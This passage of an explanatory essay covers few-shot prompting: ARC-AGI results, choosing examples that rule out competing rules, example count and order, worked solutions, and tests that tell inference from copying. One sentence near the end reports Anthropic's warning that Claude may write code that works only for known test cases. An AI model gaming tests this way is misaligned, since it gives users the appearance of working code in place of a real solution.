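chance of at least one right proposal in 5,000 = 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.993

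The model's proposals fail 999 times out of 1,000, but the system almost always succeeds because it tests them. Testing would not have been enough without a model that made the right rule 312,000 times more likely than chance. Part of that advantage comes from a general preference for sensible programs, and the rest comes from the examples in the prompt. The published scores don't separate the two, but comparing a model's proposals with and without the example pairs in the prompt could.

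Similarly, running a program can show that it fails on the second pair, but the model has to come up with the next idea. Code execution also prevents the kind of mistakes GPT-4 made in 2023 when applying good rules. A system that runs code can therefore score far higher than the same model writing out the grids directly, even if both have inferred the same rule.

Training on similar puzzles is the more serious objection. *ARC Prize 2025 refinement loops drive AI reasoning progress* (2025), a summary of ARC Prize's analysis, reports that models used the test's correct colour code without being told it, so they must have seen ARC puzzles in training. That can't have given them the answers to puzzles that ARC Prize keeps private, but it may have taught them what kind of rule to expect. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, writes that every concept needed for the evaluation puzzles in the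 original version of ARC also appears in its training puzzles. If so, a typical ARC rule would be new only as a combination of familiar concepts, like "swap the two digits and add 3".

Vakde's own system trains a small transformer from scratch on the training puzzles and on the example pairs of the test puzzles. It learns from those pairs by updating its weights, so it isn't an example of in-context learning. It solved 44% of the ARC-AGI-1 public evaluation but only 7% of ARC-AGI-2.

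Other systems keep their weights fixed while they solve the puzzles. Frieder's best entries relied on many components, including weights from earlier reinforcement learning, and Frieder concludes that no single component explains the score. But each puzzle has a different hidden rule, and only the example pairs give information about it. The agents read those pairs, write a program, run it and read what went wrong, all within the model's context. Reasoning models can do much of the same work in their written reasoning. TAAFT's list of benchmark results, *ARC-AGI-2*, gives 85.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with chain-of-thought reasoning in April 2026.

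## Prompting for tasks that cannot be done by repetition, and checking the result

ARC's designers choose the example pairs for every puzzle, but someone writing a few-shot prompt for their own rule has to choose the examples themselves. If the examples fit more than one rule, even a perfect reasoner may give an answer the writer didn't want, so choosing them is most of the work.

### Deciding whether the examples are for a format or a rule

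Some prompts need examples only to show the form of the answer. In a typical case from Google Cloud's *Include few-shot examples*, a model turns a product description into JSON, a common text format for data, with lowercase field names. The model can already extract the facts, and a single example shows it how to write the names. A one-sentence instruction could probably do the same.

When the examples have to convey a rule, scores are harder to interpret, because better formatting can look like learning. In *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B school mathematics problems from the GSM8K test. Their scoring program looked for the final number after a marker that appeared in the examples. The model scored 3% with one example and 81% with 16. When they then asked the model to restate each final answer as a plain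 number, the same solutions scored 87% with one example and 85% with 16. The extra examples had taught the model to use the marker but had not improved its mathematics. Adding a format instruction to the single example also raised the score from 3% to 83%.

*When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* describes how the same kind of fault can make examples look harmful. Given several examples, Llama 3.3 70B tended to answer in full sentences. With five examples, the first scoring program found no label in 76% of the model's answers and gave it a score of 0.26 out of 1. A better program raised the score to 0.79. It is worth reading some of the raw answers before trusting a comparison of prompts.

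Google's *Prompt design strategies* includes a prompt with two examples that convey the rule "choose the shorter explanation". Each example has a question, a long explanation and a short one, and gives the short one as the right choice. The short explanation comes second in one example and first in the other. If it had come second both times, the examples would also have fitted the rule "choose the second explanation".

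### Choosing examples that rule out rival transformations

The prompt for "swap the two digits and add 3" has the same weakness. Its examples were 14 -> 44, 52 -> 28 and 37 -> 76, and at least four rules fit all three. They agree on 61 but not on other inputs:

| Input | Reverse all digits, add 3 | Swap the first two digits, add 3 | Swap the first and last digits, add 3 | Reverse all digits, raise only the last digit by 3 |
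|---|---|---|---|---|
| 61 | 19 | 19 | 19 | 19 |
| 81 | 21 | 21 | 21 | 11 |
| 325 | 526 | 238 | 526 | 526 |
| 614 | 419 | 167 | 419 | 419 |
| 6142 | 2419 | 1645 | 2149 | 2419 |

None of the original pairs involves carrying, so they don't show whether 81 should become 21 or 11. For 614, reversing all the digits and adding 3 gives 419, while swapping only the first two and adding 3 gives 167. An answer of 167 isn't a mistake, because the two-digit rule doesn't specify how to rearrange three digits.

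The examples need to show which rule is intended. Adding 325 -> 526 rules out swapping the first two digits, while adding 325 -> 238 instead would confirm that rule. But 325 -> 526 doesn't determine what happens to four-digit numbers, since reversing three digits is the same as exchanging the first and last. Some pairs add little information. For example, 777 -> 780 excludes only one rule in the table, the version without carrying.

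The writer can list a few other rules that fit the pairs so far, find an input on which they disagree, and add that input with its correct output. A model can help by proposing rival rules. It helps to check inputs with unusual features, such as a final zero. Here 40 reversed is 04, so the writer has to decide whether the answer is 7 or 07. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* similarly recommends examples that resemble the real use but cover edge cases, so that the model doesn't pick up an unintended pattern. Google advises showing patterns to follow instead of patterns to avoid, so "325 -> 526" is better than "325 does not become 238".

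Much of the research on choosing examples instead aims to find those most similar to the query, which works well for classification. *The Few-shot Dilemma* (Tang, Tuncel and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on sorting software requirements into those that describe a function and those that describe a quality such as security. Nearly all the models did best when the examples shared distinctive words with the query.

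Similarity to the query is a poor guide for choosing examples when a problem takes several steps. *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (Chung, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared the most and least similar examples for each query, averaging results over five models. The most similar examples worked better for classifying bank customers' questions. For geometry, number theory and detective stories, they worked worse than the least similar examples or an unselected set. The researchers think this is because two problems can have similar wording but need different methods.

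*MIRAGE* found that models apply a rule more accurately to inputs near their examples, but when the examples are all close together, more competing rules fit them. A sensible set of examples for an invented rule therefore includes some pairs that resemble the expected queries and others chosen only to distinguish between the possible rules.

When many labelled examples are available, the choice of which to use can be automated. In *Easier to Judge than to Find*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) drew random sets with one example per class and trained small networks to predict whether a set would lead to the right answer for a particular query. Their method keeps drawing sets until one passes this check. On five classification tasks, Llama 3 8B averaged 66.4% with no examples, 73.3% with a random set, 74.8% with sets chosen by shared words, and 77.6% with this method.

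They also estimated how often each query succeeds with a random set. If that rate is ρ, the chance that at least one of *K* sets works is

1 − (1 − ρ)ᴷ

Ten sets include a good one 89% of the time when ρ = 0.2, but only 10% of the time when ρ = 0.01, where further searching makes little sense. The method flags such queries as unreliable, which may be more useful than the few points of accuracy it adds.

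### Setting the number of examples

No number suits every model. For *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?*, published in July 2026, researchers had five models sort 200 news articles into four topics. The scores are macro-F1, as in the peptide experiments:

| Model | 0 examples | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash Lite | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
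| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.53 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.55 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.78 |

The best number of examples was 0, 2 or 8, depending on the model. Only Llama 3.1 8B improved by a statistically significant amount. The gains for Gemini and GPT-4o-mini were so small that confirming them would have taken about 700 articles.

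The researchers suggest that a few examples lead a capable model like Llama 3.3 70B to deliberate about them, and that more examples return it to short answers. A simpler possible explanation is that one, two or three examples can't cover four topics. The model did worst with two and partly recovered with five. The examples were also always grouped by topic, and Tang and colleagues cite evidence that mixing the labels works better. The study doesn't separate these explanations, so its warning about using few examples may apply mainly to sets that leave out some of the possible answers.

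Tang and colleagues tested up to 160 examples. On the larger of their two data sets, the performance of GPT-4o and three other models peaked at roughly 5 to 20 examples and then slowly declined. DeepSeek-V3 levelled off, Mistral 7B kept improving, and the smallest model, with 3 billion weights, got worse from the start. The models are from 2025 or earlier, so the exact peaks matter less than the variation between models.

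Anthropic's advice on how many examples to use has become less specific. In October 2025, it recommended three to five and added "More examples = better performance". By June 2026, it had dropped that slogan but kept the recommended number. The October 2026 version of its guide gives no number. Google and Google Cloud advise experimenting with the number, and warn that with too many examples a model may follow them too closely.

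All these tests used categories that the models already knew and that the instructions named. When the rule exists only in the examples, the prompt needs some, and a useful minimum is the smallest set that excludes every other rule the writer can think of. For the digit rule, that might be the three original pairs, one pair with carrying, and one or two with longer numbers. Another pair is worth adding if it resolves an ambiguity that the others leave.

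### Arranging and trimming the examples

Earlier studies of classification found that order matters less as examples accumulate. Chung and colleagues found the reverse for examples with written-out reasoning, where accuracy varied more between random orders as the number of examples grew. They then looked for a better order. They turned each example into a vector that represents its content and measured how sharply the path through the vectors turns:

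total turning = θ₂ + θ₃ + … + θₙ₋₁

Here θᵢ is the angle between the step from example *i* − 1 to example *i* and the step from *i* to *i* + 1. If three examples lie at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 0), the path is straight and the angle is 0°. If the third lies at (0, 1) instead, the angle is 135°.

Orders with less turning tended to give better results. On geometry with 64 examples, a smooth order raised GPT-5.2's score from 75.4% to 80.8%, but Qwen3-14B did very slightly worse with one on number theory with 128 examples. As a control, Chung and colleagues built orders that kept related examples together but had sharp turns. The smooth order scored higher in all 16 comparisons, by 0.2 to 7.7 points.

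These prompts had at least 16 examples with full solutions, so they are only indirect evidence about a prompt with six short pairs. Still, it takes no extra work to put the plain two-digit pairs first, then the one with carrying, then the longer numbers. It also takes little work to run the prompt with the pairs in two or three different orders, and if the answer changes with the order, that is a reason to doubt it.

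Anthropic and Google Cloud recommend enclosing examples in XML-style tags, which mark where each begins and ends. Google adds that all examples should have the same format, including spaces and line breaks. OpenAI's *Prompt engineering* puts instructions first, examples next and extra background near the end, while Anthropic puts long documents at the top, above the instructions and examples. Each company is writing about its own models, and OpenAI's order is partly meant to reduce costs, because the service can reuse earlier computation and charge less when the unchanging text comes first.

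Examples are often longer than they need to be. In *How Much Prompt Is Enough?*, Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour (2026) shortened examples that showed six models how to break programming requests into logical statements. They used a method from software testing that cuts pieces out of an input as long as the result stays the same. On average, they could remove 65% of the characters without changing the logical content of the output. They could cut most of the explanatory prose but had to keep the identifiers, the listed constraints and the logical expressions.

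The quality of a trimmed prompt depends on the queries used to guide the trimming, and Alfageeh and colleagues used only two sets of requests. Someone who trimmed the digit prompt while testing only 61 and 43 would find that 81 -> 21 makes no difference and delete it, even though it is the only pair that shows carrying.

### Worked solutions and reasoning models

An example can include the steps between input and output, as in 325 -> 523 -> 526. Whether this helps depends on whether the model already knows the procedure.

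Worked examples can lower a model's accuracy on familiar mathematics. Pushkin and colleagues report that Mathstral, a model tuned for mathematical reasoning, solved 83.8% of the GSM8K problems with no examples and at most 74.2% with worked solutions from the data set. Qwen2.5-7B fell only from 88.6% to 87.6% at best, though the paper's discussion gives the latter figure as 83.4%, which contradicts its own results. Llama 3.1 8B, which is less likely to work through a problem unprompted, rose from 67.3% to as much as 80.3%.

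The wording of the solutions seems to have been much of the problem. Mathstral scored up to 85.5% when the examples were solutions it had written itself after a prompt to think step by step, close to the 86.1% it reached with that prompt and no examples. Qwen and Llama did slightly better with their own solutions than with no examples. Chung and colleagues also found that models learned more from their own solutions, even when some were wrong, than from solutions in the data set or from a stronger model.

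Pushkin and colleagues published in August 2026, but they tested models from 2024 with 7 or 8 billion weights. More importantly, GSM8K requires only school arithmetic, so the examples contained no new rule and could do little except distract the models. The finding is therefore a good reason to leave out worked examples when a model already knows the task, but it is weak evidence about tasks the model doesn't know.

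Chung and colleagues tested reasoning models with up to 128 worked examples. On geometry, Qwen3-14B improved from 66.2% with 16 examples to 73.1% with 128, and wrote 24% less reasoning. With reasoning switched off, it scored 65.8% with the same 128 examples. Llama 3.3 70B, which is not a reasoning model, could get worse at mathematics as examples were added. Chung and colleagues conclude that reasoning models benefit from more examples, but some of their results don't support this. GPT-5.2's geometry score barely changed (76.0% and 75.8%), and Qwen3-14B fell from 76.0% to 72.7% on the detective stories.

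Worked examples can help a lot when a task requires judgements the model wouldn't make on its own. Su, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Synthetic Rationale Supervision for Disease Prediction*, asked small Qwen models to predict from health records who would develop dementia within five years. They measured how often a model ranked someone who developed dementia above someone who didn't, so guessing gives 0.5. The models averaged 0.552 with a plain question, 0.563 when asked to reason first, and 0.648 with five worked examples. With the examples, the models focused more on specific warning signs such as stroke and delirium, and less on common conditions such as high blood pressure.

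OpenAI advised users of its earlier reasoning models to "Try zero shot first, then few shot", as quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. OpenAI's newest guide, *Using GPT-6.2*, has no advice on few-shot examples. Anthropic still recommends them for reasoning models, with each example giving a problem, the method and the expected answer. For an invented rule, the method is worth including if the input and output leave it unclear. For example, the middle step in 325 -> 523 -> 526 shows that the rule reverses the digits before adding 3.

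### Stating the rule and holding examples back

Google's two guides differ on whether a prompt with examples also needs instructions. Google Cloud advises always including clear instructions, because a model may otherwise pick up an unintended pattern. *Prompt design strategies* suggests that a writer can leave them out if the examples are clear enough. The *MatheMagic* results suggest that Google Cloud's advice is safer when the writer knows the rule.

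A written rule can be as ambiguous as examples. "Swap the digits and add 3" doesn't determine the output for 614 either. An unambiguous version is "Reverse the order of all the digits, then add 3 to the resulting number", which the example 325 -> 526 confirms. The rule and the examples must agree, since models sometimes follow a wrong rule even when the examples contradict it. If the writer doesn't know the rule, the model can propose one and a program can test it, as in the refinement loops described earlier.

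The writer should set some pairs aside before settling on a prompt. With ten pairs, six might go into the prompt and four stay out, including one with carrying and one with three digits. The pairs in the prompt can't serve as a test, because the model can repeat them. Held-out pairs also become less useful as a test once they have guided many revisions, so it is best to leave one or two unused until the end.

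Testing on held-back pairs also reveals when Claude has written code that works only for the known test cases, a fault Anthropic warns about. Anthropic suggests asking for a general solution that handles all valid inputs. OpenAI recommends keeping a set of tests for any prompt in regular use and staying on the same exact version of the model, since two versions from the same family can respond differently.

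### Telling inference from repetition

A good score on held-back pairs shows that a prompt works, but not how the model arrives at its answers. If that matters, for example because future inputs will be unlike the examples, a few further tests can narrow the possible explanations. The prompts for these tests should include the examples but not the rule, because a model given the rule doesn't have to infer it.

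1. Remove the examples. Any score that remains comes from the model's prior knowledge or from the wording of the prompt.
2. Write a short program that returns the output of the nearest example, and compare its answers with the model's.
3. Shuffle the outputs, so that the examples read 14 -> 28, 52 -> 76 and 37 -> 44. A model that still answers 19 for 61 isn't relying on the pairing it was shown.
4. Change the rule to "swap the two digits and add 5". The examples become 14 -> 46, 52 -> 30 and 37 -> 78, and the answer for 61 becomes 21. A model that answers 19 has kept the old rule.
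5. Try inputs unlike the examples, such as three-digit numbers, after adding a pair that settles what should happen to them.

Consider three imaginary models. The copier repeats the output of the nearest example. The retriever learned "swap the two digits and add 3" in training and uses the examples only to recognize it. The third model works the rule out from the pairs. The scores below are invented to show the pattern each would produce, and no real model was tested:

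| Test (invented scores, % right) | Copier | Retriever | Model that infers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original examples, new two-digit numbers | 0 | 97 | 95 |
| No examples | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Shuffled outputs, scored by the original rule | 0 | 92 | 6 |
| Rule changed to "add 5", scored by the new rule | 0 | 0 | 94 |
| Three-digit numbers, with 325 -> 526 added | 0 | 8 | 88 |
| Share of answers in the first test that repeat the nearest example's output | 100 | 0 | 1 |

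The changed rule completely separates the retriever from the model that infers, which the ordinary test can't do. A program that copies the output of the nearest example scores zero throughout because every input has a different output under this rule. In a task with only two labels, that program might get 80% right, so a score of 82% would be very little evidence that a model had inferred the rule.

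A strong reasoning model may still answer 19 if it detects that the shuffled outputs fit "swap and add 3" when matched to the right inputs. Replacing the outputs with random numbers prevents this. The training data may also have included "swap and add 5", so it is better to test several constants, including unusual ones like 17. A model that handles all of them has at least inferred the constant from the examples, even if it had already learned to swap digits in training.

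It also helps to sort the results by distance from the nearest example, as in *MIRAGE*, and to read the wrong answers. A model that often answers 28 for the query 61 is copying the output of the example 52 -> 28. Each of these tests needs dozens of queries and more than one set of examples, because a single query proves little.

Chung and colleagues applied the same idea to worked solutions. They kept every geometry question and final answer but replaced all the written reasoning with the reasoning from the first example. With 16 examples, this made almost no difference. With 128, it lowered Qwen3-8B's score from 67.0% to 65.8% and Qwen3-14B's from 73.1% to 70.6%. They take this as direct evidence that the models absorb procedures from the examples, but the effect is modest. Even with the wrong reasoning, Qwen3-8B kept most of what it had gained between 16 and 128 examples, and Qwen3-14B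 kept about half.

### Checking answers when no reference exists

Nobody has the right answer yet for the inputs that matter most, but a program can still check properties that any right answer must have. Under the digit rule, subtracting 3 from the output must leave a number with the same digits as the input. For the input 61, this check accepts 19, since 19 − 3 = 16, and rejects the copied answer 28, since 28 − 3 = 25.

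A weaker property would have missed it. Reversing a number doesn't change its remainder when divided by 9, so the output must have the same remainder as the input plus 3. Both 19 and 28 pass this check. No property of this kind can distinguish 419 from 167 as the output for 614, since subtracting 3 from either leaves the original three digits in a different order. Passing such a check rules out some errors but doesn't confirm the rule. In everyday conversions, comparable properties are that the number of records stays the same, the totals agree and every date is a valid calendar date.

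Another check is to run the transformation backwards. Subtracting 3 from 419 and reversing the digits gives 614 again. This catches mistakes in applying a rule, but it can miss a wrong rule. If the model had swapped the first two digits of 614 and added 3, it would have got 167, and undoing those steps also gives 614. The check can also reject a correct answer. Under the reversal rule, 40 becomes 7, but going backwards gives 4 because the leading zero in 04 was dropped. Where possible, a program should run the transformation backwards. If a model does it, the original input must not be in its prompt, because the model may copy it.

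Asking the model to check its own answer takes the least effort. Anthropic suggests asking Claude to verify its answer against stated criteria, and describes this as reliable for code and mathematics. The exception is Claude Opus 5, which checks its work without being asked and may check too much if told to. OpenAI also recommends asking GPT-6.2 to verify that it has completed the work. Such a check is more useful when the criteria come from outside the model, like the digit property above, because a model that has inferred the wrong rule will probably check its answer against that same rule.

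Running the query again with different sets of examples can reveal some errors, because at least one answer must be wrong if the answers disagree. Matching answers may still share an error, for instance because none of the sets includes an example that requires carrying.

The remaining option is for an expert to review a sample. The sample should be drawn at random from each kind of input so that it includes rare kinds. If an expert finds no errors among 60 randomly chosen answers, the true error rate is probably below 5%, because a model with a 5% error rate would have only about a 5% chance of getting all 60 right.

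The choice of what an expert checks matters as much as the size of the sample. Su and colleagues had a clinical expert rate explanations that linked patients' records to whether they developed dementia. The expert found the explanations medically accurate and faithful to the records. Yet models trained to write such an explanation before predicting scored much lower than models trained to predict directly (0.604 against 0.734, on the same scale as before). The explanations came from a model that already knew the outcome, and many of the risk factors they mentioned are also common in people who never develop dementia. A plausible explanation is therefore weak evidence that an answer is right, so experts should work out their own answers for the sampled inputs before they see the model's.
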